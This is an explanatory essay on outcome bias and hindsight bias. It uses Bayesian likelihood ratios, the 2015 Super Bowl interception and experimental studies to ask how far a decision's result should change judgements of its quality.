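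Suppose she was 80% confident that the evidence favoured Cleveland. Suppose also that players choose the city the evidence favours 60% of the time. Of a hundred such cases, 80 have evidence that favours Cleveland, and in 32 of those the player leaves anyway. The other 20 have evidence that favours Miami, and in 12 of those he leaves. After the announcement, her confidence that she read the evidence correctly should fall to 32/44, or about 73%, so she can still reasonably believe that she was right and unlucky.

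After a surprising event, the evaluator should lose some confidence in her reading of the evidence, even though good evidence sometimes misleads. Bronfman illustrates this with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks one and tosses it ten times, and it lands heads every time. A fair coin can do that, but the ten heads still count against its being fair. An observer who began 99.99% sure that the coin was fair should now be about 91% sure.

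Bronfman also considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticise people using facts they could not have known. He compares two diners who are trying to eat more healthily. One gives in to a slice of cherry cake, and the other tells him he should have resisted, without mentioning that she dislikes cherries. She may be right, but the cake did not test her own resolve. Someone who reads a file after the accident is in a similar position, because she has not shown that she would have read it better before. Bronfman suggests that a fairer critic would admit that she might have reasoned the same way, and say that the outcome helps everyone see a better way to reason.

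This answers the complaint about manners well, but what the evidence supported doesn't settle how good the decision was, because people can't always be expected to see everything that follows from what they know. A company's statistician should know how to write a regression formula, so if the company relied on the wrong version, the cancer is evidence of a fault. But if the documents supported predicting the derailment only through reasoning that no competent engineer would have found, the derailment may change an evaluator's view of the documents without lowering her opinion of the engineer.

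Bronfman allows exceptions to his argument. Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship share the same evidence about whether its only liferaft will reach the shore. The raft has room for everyone, but it is a little less likely to arrive if it is nearly full. If the evidence supports confidence in the raft, most of them will get on, making it less safe. A safe landing could then be a sign that the evidence had looked discouraging. The same difficulty arises when manufacturers add safeguards because they suspect a danger, since their response to the evidence changes the result.

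### Would an ideal reasoner need the result?

The most serious philosophical objection to Hedden's second argument is that a perfectly rational person would already know what a given body of evidence supports, so an event could not change her mind about it. According to the objection, people can know this through reason alone, just as they can know what follows from a set of premises. Standard Bayesian models build in this idea by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. In the forgotten-formula case, the ideal reasoner never forgets the formula. On this view, people who reassess the evidence after the event do so only because they had already fallen short of the ideal.

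Hedden first notes that this would concede little to the critics. Psychologists present hindsight bias as an embarrassing human weakness, but it is much less embarrassing if its only fault is that people are not logically omniscient, which everybody already knew. And since people aren't omniscient, it is still right for them to learn from the result. Someone who has forgotten a formula makes a second mistake by ignoring the diagnosis.

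Hedden also denies that an ideal reasoner would be certain. With unlimited speed and flawless logic, she would know every logical truth, but she might not know how to balance simplicity against fit with the evidence, because the right balance may not follow from any obvious premises. He thinks the basic truths of ethics probably don't follow from obvious premises either. Hedden and Dorst add that some facts about how strongly evidence supports a claim may be too precise for anyone to know.

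Hedden borrows a case about logic from the philosopher David Christensen. An ideally rational woman finds a correct proof of a complex theorem, then hears that somebody put a drug in her coffee. The drug makes 99% of people commit subtle logical errors without noticing, and the other 1% are immune. Even though her proof is correct, it would be unreasonable for her to assume that she is immune. She should therefore have some doubt about the proof, and so about the theorem.

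The case is persuasive about people who have been warned of a drug, but most evaluators have had no such warning. Bronfman points out that everyone still has evidence of their own fallibility, from past errors and often from being tired, distracted or biased at the time. Hedden says he has no conclusive argument about ideal reasoners, but he hardly needs one for judging real evaluators, because none of them is ideal and his fallback position covers them all.

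An awkward consequence of the fallback is that two evaluators with the same file may be entitled to give the result different weights. A surgeon who understands the scans perfectly should learn nothing about them from the patient's death, while a juror who finds them baffling may learn a good deal. So the person least able to judge the decision has the best excuse for relying on how it turned out, though it would usually be better for the juror to ask the surgeon.

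### Being unsure of one's own past opinion

Dorst's argument about memory assumes that people are unsure exactly what their earlier probability was and trust that it was correlated with the truth. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, he argues that only a fool would fail to meet either condition. His example is from the summer of 2024, when people were asking whether Joe Biden was too old to campaign effectively. Someone who answers "75%" would struggle to say whether she thinks this is slightly more or slightly less likely than getting at least one tails in two coin tosses.

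Trust in one's earlier opinion fixes the direction of the change, and one more assumption fixes the size. Suppose that a woman looking back regards her earlier opinions as well calibrated, so that things she thought 90% likely happened 90% of the time. Write X for her earlier probability for an event e, which she can't now recall exactly. Then the covariance between X and the truth of e is simply the variance of X, and:

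E(X | e) − E(X) = Var(X) / E(X)

If she thinks it equally likely that she was 60% or 90% confident, her estimate is 75% before she learns what happened. The variance is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, and dividing it by 0.75 gives 0.03. If she then learns that the event happened, she should add 0.03 to her estimate, raising it to 78%.

That is a small change. Dorst illustrates the typical experimental finding with people who say 60% beforehand and later recall having said 70%. By this formula, a rise of ten points from 60% requires a standard deviation of about 24 points, which means being as unsure as someone who can't tell whether she had been 36% or 84% confident. A few people may be that unsure about a vague political question, but most people who gave a number earlier the same day probably aren't. Dorst himself says that he has not shown the usual amount of hindsight bias to be rational, and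 that people may trust their earlier opinions too much.

Readers who denied that there is a "real" opinion behind a stated number rejected the argument's first step. One said that candidates who learn the right answers after an exam can't claim that they "really" knew them when they sat it. The objection is fair if the examiner still has the paper. But if the paper is lost and a good student is trying to remember what she wrote, learning that the right answer was 1848 should make her more confident that she wrote 1848. Dorst replied that a stated number may be a poor report of what people thought, but this reply works only if they thought something more definite than they said.

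Hedden's argument doesn't depend on hidden opinions, because evidence can support a conclusion that nobody drew from it. A study's results can also fit Dorst's argument but not Hedden's. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had before they knew it. The change in memory is in the direction Dorst would expect, but the change in foreseeability is the reverse of the one Hedden defends.

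### Which experiments can the argument excuse?

The argument also applies to experiments in which participants must interpret the evidence themselves. Hedden cites one in which a psychiatric patient tells his therapist that he has been thinking about harming someone, and she does not report the threat. Participants who knew that the patient later injured the person thought the therapist's evidence had pointed more strongly to violence than other participants did. Even if they had all the therapist's evidence, it didn't include a probability of violence, and most of them presumably had little idea how often such thoughts lead to an attack. It was therefore reasonable for them to raise their estimates somewhat because of the outcome, as it was for the people who read the conflicting documents about the railway.

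Evaluators lose this excuse for using the outcome when the experimenter states the odds. In the story about the bypass operation, the physician and the students both knew that 8% of patients die. A student might still be unsure whether operating was right, because she could not do the calculation or did not know how to weigh five extra years against the risk of death. But the operation had a 92% chance of success whether or not it was the right choice. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the patient's death can't help her decide. In the formula above, stated odds make the variance zero. If students still think less of the physician after a death, they either doubted the 8%, applied it differently to this patient, or made a mistake.

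The same goes for simple card draws. Anyone who knows that a quarter of the deck is spades knows how strongly that supports expecting a spade, and drawing one does not change that support. Sanchirico describes a similar case, an experiment by Kelman, Fallas and Folger in which people judged gamblers who could not have known that a die was loaded. The rolls might show that the die was loaded, but not that the gamblers had any reason to think so.

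Bets that require a calculation fall in between. For students who could not calculate the odds in the two-deck bets, a win was some evidence that the odds had been good, just as the cancer was evidence for one version of the formula. Students who could calculate them had no such reason to count the win as evidence. An experimenter could separate the two groups by first asking each student for the probability.

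Dorst points to an experiment in which giving people clear objective probabilities reduced or eliminated their hindsight bias. His argument predicts this, since people who know the odds also know how likely they had thought the outcome was. But the experiment is weak support for his argument, because a clear figure is easier to remember than a vague impression, and better memory would reduce the bias even if it were irrational.

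Hedden accuses researchers of a "fallacy fallacy", thinking that something is a fallacy when it isn't. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replied in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise these principles, use them in their explanations, and design and interpret studies with them in mind. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

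Gerken has a good case about the psychologists. Looking back on his doctoral work, Fischhoff described his contribution as devising tasks that could show hindsight bias separately from the real learning that can come from knowing what happened. Baron and Hershey discussed the legitimate use of outcomes at length and stated the odds in their stories. Lawyers have been less careful. Sanchirico searched the large literature that applies hindsight bias to law and found only two references to the legitimate use of outcomes, both in footnotes.

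Even so, the principle is easier to recognise than to control for. An experimenter can deal with hidden facts by giving participants the whole file, but this doesn't reduce their uncertainty about what the file supports, and a longer file may increase it. The railway study is open to this objection in a way that the bypass study is not.

Lipshitz holds that psychologists can study judgement by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. They can measure how much a patient's death lowers people's opinion of a surgeon, and whether the effect is larger when the scans are hard to read, without deciding how large it should be. But anyone who wants to correct these judgements has to decide how much the outcome should count. Sanchirico warns that an irrational adjustment may make up for people's failure to make a rational one. Suppose that a derailment should raise a juror's estimate of the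 risk visible in the file by ten points. If she overlooks that inference but hindsight bias adds eight points, removing the bias would leave her estimate ten points too low instead of two.

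## How far should one result move the verdict, and in which direction?

We can say that a juror gave a derailment too much weight only if we have some idea of the right weight, which the likelihood ratio provides. Dividing an evaluator's odds after the result by her odds before it gives the likelihood ratio she in effect applied. If that ratio is further from 1 than the one she can defend, she has overreacted.

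By her own estimates, the shareholder who thought the president's dismissal was 70% likely to be sound should have dropped to 48% when it failed. Suppose she dropped to 20%. Her odds fell from 2.33 to 0.25, so she multiplied them by about 0.11 instead of 0.4. Even a higher estimate of how often unsound dismissals fail wouldn't justify that drop. Sound ones fail 20% of the time and unsound ones can't fail more than 100% of the time, so the ratio of the two rates can't go below 0.2, which would leave her at 32%.

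A similar limit applies to any decision, because a failure can't multiply the odds that the decision was sound by less than the rate at which sound decisions fail. Suppose 60% of well-planned restaurants close within five years. An investor who was 70% confident in a restaurant's plan should still be at least 58% confident in it if the restaurant closes in that time, even if every badly planned restaurant does too.

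Duke's *resulting* therefore comes in degrees. In its most extreme form, an evaluator puts the probability that a decision was good at 0% after every failure and 100% after every success. An evaluator who moves less than that, but still further than the likelihood ratio supports, makes a smaller version of the same mistake.

When a prior is strong, it can take several failures to bring it below even odds. The shareholder who had read the chief executive's papers began at 95% and dropped only to 88% after one failure. If he handles every dismissal the same way, and luck in one is independent of luck in the next, three failures in a row would leave her at 55%, and a fourth would bring her to 33%.

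Results often come as amounts, such as a year's profit. Hermalin (2017), in *Biased Monitors*, uses a standard model for this case, in which both the manager's ability and the luck in each year's result follow bell curves. The owners' best estimate of his ability is then a weighted average of what they thought before and what they have seen since:

new estimate = (τ × prior estimate + n × η × average result) / (τ + n × η)

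Here n is the number of years, τ is the precision of the prior estimate and η is the precision of one year's result. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisier figure gets less weight. Suppose the owners' estimate of what a manager adds to annual profit has a standard deviation of $2 million, and the effect of luck on annual profit has a standard deviation of $6 million. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/36, so the prior counts nine times as much as one year's result. If the first year comes in $10 million below expectation, the owners should lower their estimate by $1 million. After nine years, the record would count as much as the prior.

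### The verdict on the result that did not happen

An evaluator can check her verdict by asking what she would have concluded from the opposite result. The shareholder's verdicts after success and after failure, weighted by their respective chances of 71% and 29%, must average to the 70% she started with.

Suppose she would have lowered her estimate to 48% after a failure but left it at 70% after a success, because success is a chief executive's job. Her average estimate, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would then be about 64%. She could have predicted beforehand that seeing the result would lower her estimate by six points on average. Either she gives failure too much weight, or she should give success some credit.

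The test detects lopsided evaluators but can miss those who overreact in both directions. Someone who goes to 0% after every failure and 100% after every success has an average of 71%, which is almost exactly right. We can catch this error by checking how many of the decisions given each rating were sound. Of the 29 failed dismissals in a hundred that he rates at 0%, 14 were sound, so he is wrong about nearly half of them. If an evaluator's verdicts deserve trust, about 48% of the decisions she rates at 48% should prove, on full inspection, to have been sound.

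### How verdicts go too far

An evaluator may count a result that adds nothing to what he already knows about the decision. Suppose a man drove a colleague to the airport, knowing that she had left two hours to spare. A tyre burst, she missed her flight, and he now thinks less of her planning. He already knew her plan, so the missed flight adds no evidence about its quality, and any change in his verdict is too large.

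Another mistake is to neglect the prior. On hearing of the failure, the shareholder who has read the chief executive's papers might ignore what she learned from them and reason as though she had started from even odds. She would end at 29% instead of 88%. Hermalin gives the textbook example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, about a hundred healthy ones will test positive alongside the one who is ill, so a positive result means a chance of illness below 1%. People who try the problem often answer over 90%. He adds that owners who give a manager too much credit or blame for what the market did make the same error in his formula, because they treat profit as a more precise signal than it is. From the verdict alone, an observer can't tell whether the owners forgot the prior or overrated the year's profit.

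People can also count one result twice. After a patient dies, a critic may infer that the physician's scans must have shown a risk above 8%, and think less of the decision to operate. That inference can be fair, but if he then lowers his verdict again because the patient died, he has counted the death twice. In the shareholder's case, applying the ratio of 0.4 a second time would take her from 48% to 27%. This mistake is easy to miss when one failure has several visible effects. The chief executive in Duke's story mentioned two failed replacements and falling sales. If sales fell because the replacements failed, the fall adds little to the case against him.

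A terrible result is stronger evidence of a bad decision than a mild result only if worse decisions tend to produce worse harm, though it feels stronger either way. A trader's enormous loss, for example, suggests that he made an enormous bet. But suppose a nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient falls. Whether he bruises an elbow or breaks a hip may depend only on how he lands. If so, the broken hip is no better evidence of carelessness than the bruise. The possible harm does matter to the quality of the nurse's decision, since a frail patient needs more care, but it matters just as much if the patient never falls.

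### One interception

Pete Carroll's decision to pass at the end of the 2015 Super Bowl is a good case to measure because football leagues keep records. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* counts 66 touchdowns and no interceptions on 108 passes from the one-yard line that season before the Super Bowl. Over five years, passes from there led to touchdowns 50.1% of the time and turnovers 1.9% of the time, compared with 54.1% and 1.5% for runs. Duke writes that teams attempted 66 such passes that season, but she seems to have mistaken the number of touchdowns for the number of attempts. Sports Illustrated (2015) also gives 66 touchdowns, from 115 attempts. Duke's longer-run interception rate of about 2% is close to Grantland's 1.9%, which covers all turnovers on those passes.

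Suppose defenders intercept 2% of well-chosen passes from the one-yard line and 3% of badly chosen ones. An evaluator who thought it 70% likely that Carroll had chosen well should multiply her odds by 2/3 after the interception, which lowers her estimate to 61%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so the rarity of interceptions after either kind of call doesn't justify a larger change. To fall from 70% to 10%, roughly where the headline writers stood, she would have to believe that defenders intercept 42% of badly chosen passes. The season's 108 passes without an interception were about three times as likely under a 2% rate as under a 3% rate, and with the interception in the final included, the record is still about twice as likely under the 2% rate.

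Some critics objected to the kind of pass, a short throw across the middle of the field, where several defenders can reach the ball. If they think defenders intercept 6% of such throws, the interception should lower their confidence in the call from 70% to 44%. But they can see on film what kind of pass it was, so they can make their argument without mentioning the interception.

Whether Carroll chose well depends on what else he could have done. CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, a post on the blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton, works this out. It assumes that Seattle had time for only two runs, but that an incomplete pass would stop the clock and allow a third play. A run scores 85% of the time. A pass scores 50% of the time, falls incomplete 49% of the time and goes to a defender 1% of the time. The chance of scoring by passing first and then running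 twice if necessary is:

0.50 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.15²) = 0.979

The 85% looks high, since Seattle's star runner, Marshawn Lynch, had scored on only five of twelve attempts from one yard over three seasons. The last column therefore repeats the calculation with Grantland's five-year league averages.

| Plan | Chance of a touchdown, CITP's rates | Chance of a touchdown, league averages |
|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 97.75% | 78.1% |
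| Pass, run, run | 97.90% | 87.6% |
| Run, pass, run | 98.75% | 87.9% |
| Run, run, run (if time allowed) | 99.66% | 88.8% |

CITP concludes that passing first was reasonable but that passing on the next play would have been better. Readers disputed whether Seattle had time for three runs. Even if it did, passing first lowered the team's chances by less than two percentage points on either set of rates. The table leaves out some of what a coach must consider, including how much time New England would have to respond after a quick touchdown.

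Grantland still calls the pass a bad decision. New England had been the worst team in the league at stopping runs of this kind, and Seattle the second best at making them. Carroll could have known this before the play, so it is a proper reason to criticise him. The interception adds very little to that criticism.

The interception raised New England's chance of winning from 12% to 99%, according to a statistical model cited by Grantland, perhaps the largest swing on one play in the history of the championship. But the same pass, intercepted in the first quarter of an unimportant match, would have been equally good evidence about the choice of play. Grantland points out that a fumble by Lynch would have been about as likely as an interception and just as costly, yet headlines probably would not have called the decision to run the worst call in history.

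The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2015), put an informal version of the consistency test to Carroll's critics by asking whether they would have attacked the coach for a risky decision if the receiver had caught the ball and won him the Super Bowl. Henderson thought there was almost no chance that more than a handful would have. The same game offers a partial check, because at the end of the first half Carroll had passed up a fairly safe three points to try for a touchdown, and it worked. According to The Conversation, the television announcers questioned both decisions, but the reactions afterwards differed with the outcomes. When a reader mentioned the earlier gamble, Henderson replied that he had thought it a bad decision at the time and still did.

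His test is fair to critics who call the risk itself foolish, since the risk was the same whether or not the receiver caught the ball. It is too strict for viewers who were unsure of the odds and learned something about them from the interception. If an interception has a 2% chance, a 49-point drop in a viewer's opinion when it happens balances an average rise of just one point when it doesn't, and nobody would notice so small a rise in the next day's newspapers. The better complaint against the critics is that one interception could not justify so large a drop.

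### When a better result is worse news

So far, success has counted in favour of a decision and failure against it. This holds if there are only two possible results and sound decisions succeed more often than unsound ones. But when results vary in size, a larger success may be less favourable evidence about the decision than a smaller one.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when this can't happen. He calls one observation more favourable than another if it leaves the evaluator with a better opinion of quality whatever her prior was, provided that she was not already certain. If decisions are either sound or unsound, result x is more favourable than result y exactly when:

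P(x | S) / P(x | U) > P(y | S) / P(y | U)

If this holds whenever x is the better result, the results have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. The ratio then rises as results improve, so a better result is always more favorable evidence about the decision.

Suppose sound investments return 8% a year on average and unsound ones 4%, and both returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The likelihood ratio for a return of x% is e^(0.04(x − 6)), which rises with x without limit. It equals 1 at a return of 6%, which Milgrom would call neutral news. A profit of 5% is therefore slightly bad news about the decision.

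Milgrom also gives a small example in which the property fails. A venture's profit is the sum of the manager's effort, which lies between 0 and 0.9, and luck, which is either 0 or 1. A manager whose venture earns 1.0 must have made less effort than one whose venture earns 0.1, because a profit of 1.0 can arise only from good luck and no effort, and a profit of 0.1 only from an effort of 0.1 without luck.

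Recklessness breaks the condition in a more familiar way. Keep the averages of 8% and 4%, but suppose the unsound investors are gamblers whose returns have a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 10. An evaluator who begins 70% confident that an investor chose soundly should then respond like this:

| Return | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the choice was sound |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 0.08 | 16% |
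| −5% | 1.3 | 76% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 88% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 8% |

A 40% gain is stronger evidence of a bad decision than a 20% loss, because careful investors almost never make 40% in a year. A small loss is weak evidence of a good decision, since gamblers seldom lose so little. An evaluator who knows only that the investor made a profit should still raise her opinion of the decision, because 79% of the careful investors make a profit, compared with 55% of the gamblers. But she would be wrong to assume that a bigger profit should raise her opinion further.

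### Success that depends on luck

Top performers can be less able on average than people just below them, even when nobody takes reckless risks. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this with two simple models in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2012. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes both models. In one, people of differing skill make repeated attempts at something, and each success makes the next more likely. When this feedback is strong, people with extreme numbers of successes are less skilled on average than people with somewhat fewer. Likewise, the people who fail most are not the least skilled.

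The two men explain in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, that the strength of the feedback in the 2012 model varies between settings and the evaluator doesn't know how strong it is. In an invented example, half of the performers are skilled and succeed 70% of the time, while the ordinary half succeed 50% of the time. Each makes ten attempts. In three quarters of markets the attempts are independent, but in the rest every later attempt repeats the first result. Someone with nine successes must come from an independent market, where only 1% of ordinary performers do so well, and is 93% likely to be skilled. Someone with ten successes probably comes from a market where the first success guaranteed the other nine, and is only 61% likely to be skilled. Similarly, a performer with no successes is 37% likely to be skilled, but one with three successes is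 only 7% likely to be.

If the evaluator knew which kind of market she was looking at, ten successes would indicate more skill than any other record in either kind. The reversal occurs because she doesn't know, and a perfect record is evidence about the market as well as the person. Denrell gives the same intuition on his website, where he says that extreme performance is a sign that the rich are getting richer, not of exceptional skill.

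The other 2012 model replaces feedback with random noise. Oikofuge explains its result by saying that brilliant people are rare, so moderately able people who got lucky outnumber them at the top. That may well be true, but it can't produce a reversal by itself, because Milgrom's condition covers every prior, including one on which brilliance is extremely rare. In Hermalin's model, a higher profit also always raises the estimate of ability, however little weight it gets. In a later paper, Denrell and Liu show that a reversal also needs noise with fat tails, meaning that luck produces enormous swings more often than a bell curve allows. A result far beyond the reach of skill is then almost as likely for an ordinary person as for an able one, so the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1 and the evaluator should return most of the way to her prior.

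This can defeat a policy of choosing only the best results. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a journal editor whose referee rates a paper correctly 80% of the time, two grades too high 10% of the time, and two grades too low 10% of the time. If the editor accepts only papers with top ratings, their average quality may be lower than if she also accepts some with lower ratings. Suppose that of 1,000 papers, 10 are excellent, 190 good and 800 fair, each one grade apart. The referee will rate 88 as excellent, but 80 of those will be fair. Every paper he rates good will be good.

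The referee's pattern of errors is artificial, and economists first proved that such reversals are possible by constructing noise that produces them. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) extends the result to quality that follows an exponential or Pareto distribution, in which very high values are more common than under a bell curve. With suitable noise, the lower signal is then the better news in most pairs of signals. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) find a related effect in a model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking. As selection continues, the survivors' average skill may rise at first and then fall.

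There is some evidence of the pattern outside the models. Oikofuge reports a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, which compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test taken for military service. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (about €60,000), then levelled off, and were slightly lower at the very top. Denrell and Liu's models would lead us to expect this, but it doesn't show that luck explains the top salaries, because the test didn't measure motivation or social skill, which the highest-paid jobs may reward more.

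Denrell and Liu later found a reversal in the middle of the scale instead. Among action and adventure films, average audience ratings first rise with ticket sales, then fall, then rise again. They attribute the fall to the way studios and cinemas divide their resources. A few films get large budgets and open in many cinemas, while most get little of either. Middling sales are poor for a film with that start, so they suggest a weak film. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas, don't show this dip. An evaluator who knew how widely a film had opened could compare it with others that opened as widely, and would have much less reason to expect films with higher sales to be worse.

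## Do people update on results by the right amount?

To test whether people overreact to a result, an experimenter has to know how much they should react. The simplest solution is to give them all the facts and the odds, so that the result shouldn't change their rating of the decision at all. Any difference between their ratings after success and after failure is then an overreaction.

In Baron and Hershey's experiment that included the bypass operation, twenty students rated fifteen medical decisions on a seven-point scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in the result, placed far apart in the questionnaire. On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it succeeded. The physician's decision to operate on the heart patient scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

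In 46% of the pairs, students rated both versions the same. They rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the measured effect is probably too small. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated the successes higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, and all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

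The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online and found the same effect. They registered their plan in advance and showed the successes and the failures to different people, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

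### Did the participants believe the story?

Sanchirico replied that the students may have imagined that the physician knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe what an experimenter tells them about the decision maker's information, but they still call the resulting judgement biased unless the person has a good reason for disbelief. That is a little unfair to the students, because the stories were simpler than any real case. The larger study by Aiyer and colleagues doesn't resolve Sanchirico's objection either, because it also used medical scenarios.

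Bets on a fair roulette wheel leave much less room for doubt. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students rated such choices on a scale from −30 to 30. They gave the gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated the choice of the certain $200 lower if the man later learned that the gamble would have won (9.3) than if he learned that it would have lost (15.1). Hidden information can't justify these differences, because nobody has private expertise about a fair wheel and the students could see without calculating that the chance of winning was 80%.

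The students might still have used "bad decision" in its everyday sense, to mean a decision that turned out badly. Baron and Hershey tested this with 29 more students. They told the students that the physician had no further relevant information, that none was available, and that somebody else performed the operation. They then kept only the ratings of students who agreed that results should not count. These students still rated decisions that turned out well 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale. In an earlier experiment with mostly the same cases but no such instructions, the gaps were 3.5 to 5 points. So doubts about the story and loose use of words may explain some of the usual effect, but they don't seem to explain all of it.

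### The mystery deck

Baron and Hershey's last experiment goes further by having the loser make a better decision than the winner. They asked 111 students on a course about decision-making to imagine that a classmate was betting for both of them. The classmate picks one of two decks and draws a card, and each of them wins $20 if it is red. One deck has 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other is a "mystery deck" of unknown composition.

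In one version, the classmate draws a red card from the mystery deck, wins, puts the card back and switches to the ordinary deck for the second bet. In another, he draws a black card, loses and also switches. The red card is evidence that the mystery deck has many red cards. If every composition was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing another red is now about two in three, so the winner lowers his chance to one in two by switching. After a black card, the chance of drawing red from the mystery deck is only about one in three, so the loser is right to switch.

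Before and after reading about the bets, the students said how much extra money they would want, or would pay, to let the classmate make further choices for them. The table shows how many students became more willing, became less willing or did not change.

| | Rose | Fell | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won both bets | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost both bets | 3 | 12 | 14 |
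| Ordinary deck first, won both bets | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost both bets | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Students who changed their minds mostly moved towards the winner, even though the loser had made the better switch. About half of those in the first two rows did not change their minds, and many students said it was impossible to judge because everything was luck.

Sanchirico suspects that many students didn't understand the probabilities. Any who didn't had only a weak excuse for judging by who won. Two draws are poor evidence of skill at this game, because a wise choice and a foolish one differed only modestly in their chance of winning, and nobody could inspect the mystery deck.

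### When money is at stake

People may be more careful when their verdict affects somebody's pay than when they answer a questionnaire. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ran a game in which evaluators won $6 if a die landed on one of their winning numbers. Each evaluator began with one winning number, and a decision maker could use his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She then saw how many he had bought and could take up to $4 from his pay, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took.

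A decision maker's choice consists entirely of how many numbers on the die he buys, so the roll adds no information about it. Yet evaluators who saw the roll took 67 cents less from him when they won than when they lost, holding his purchases constant. Each extra number he bought reduced the amount they took by only 36 cents. Bad luck therefore cost him about as much as buying two fewer numbers, or reducing his effort by 1.4 standard deviations.

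When a different group of evaluators chose the penalty before seeing the roll, each extra number saved the decision maker 57 cents. In their introduction, Brownback and Kuhn describe these evaluators as twice as responsive to effort, but they estimate the increase at 58%, and the evidence for any increase is only suggestive (p = 0.08). The evidence that luck affected the penalties is much stronger.

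Private information can't explain this result, but disappointment could, since the evaluators who punished most had just lost $6. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll and paid for any penalty out of their own money. Their penalties were 28 cents lower after a win and 20 cents lower for each extra number bought. Relative to effort, luck affected their penalties as much as it affected those of the evaluators who had a stake in the roll.

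Few evaluators tried to protect themselves from the bias. When Brownback and Kuhn let them choose whether to see the roll before setting the penalty, almost 90% looked if it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. Decision makers seem to have understood the bias better. Those who could choose what the evaluator saw revealed 85% of the lucky rolls and 46% of the unlucky ones.

### Do evaluators think worse of unlucky people?

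Someone may accept that a decision maker did his best and still penalize him for a loss, so penalties are an imperfect measure of what people believe about the decision. To measure beliefs directly, Brownback and Kuhn showed another 100 people what a decision maker had bought in one round and whether the roll had been lucky. These people then guessed his average purchase over all thirteen rounds, and could earn a dollar for a guess within 0.1 of the true average.

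People's guesses about a decision maker's purchases were 0.16 numbers higher after a lucky roll. This was a mistake, because they had already seen what he bought, and luck did not affect what decision makers bought later. But the mistake was small. Luck changed the guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation change in effort would, while it changed the penalties as much as a 1.4 standard deviation change would. Brownback and Kuhn treat biased beliefs as an important cause of the penalties. The difference in size suggests that they are a minor cause, although the guesses covered all thirteen rounds and the penalties only one.

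Hindsight may also be a cause, but it can have little effect in experiments that state the odds. It also didn't explain the link between the perceived success of the London Olympics and approval of the decision in a survey by Blank and colleagues. The correlation was 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany, and the estimated path through foreseeability was close to zero in both countries.

Their survey is better evidence about what causes the effect than about whether the effect is too large. Nobody can randomly assign people to a good or a bad Olympics, and respondents who were pleased when London was chosen in 2005 may have enjoyed the Games more for that reason.

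### When the result should count

Gerken is right that psychologists often design their studies with justified updating in mind. But an experiment in which people should not update at all can hardly show that they update too little. To test whether people use results well in ordinary cases, experimenters need results that are informative by a known amount.

In *By chance or by choice?*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021) put 282 participants, most of them students at the University of Melbourne, in groups of three. One member chose an investment for the group. The generous choice cost that member 250 of their 300 tokens and succeeded 75% of the time, while the selfish one cost 50 and succeeded 25% of the time. The other two could not see the choice. They estimated the probability that it was generous, first without a result, then supposing the investment had succeeded, and then supposing it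 had failed. The experimenters paid them according to their accuracy.

The likelihood ratio is 75/25, or 3, for a success and 1/3 for a failure. An evaluator who starts at 50% should therefore move to 75% or 25%. Erkal and colleagues compared the actual answers with Bayes' rule by fitting this equation:

log(posterior odds) = δ × log(prior odds) + γ × log(likelihood ratio)

For somebody who follows Bayes' rule, δ and γ both equal 1. A δ below 1 means that the evaluator gives too little weight to what she believed before, and a γ below 1 means that she gives too little weight to the result. The estimate of δ was 0.695. For γ it was 0.751 after a success and 0.966 after a failure, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Putting these averages into the equation gives the following beliefs that the decision maker was generous:

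| Belief before the result | After success, by Bayes' rule | After success, as estimated | After failure, by Bayes' rule | After failure, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 57% | 48% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 25% | 26% |
| 20% | 43% | 47% | 8% | 12% |

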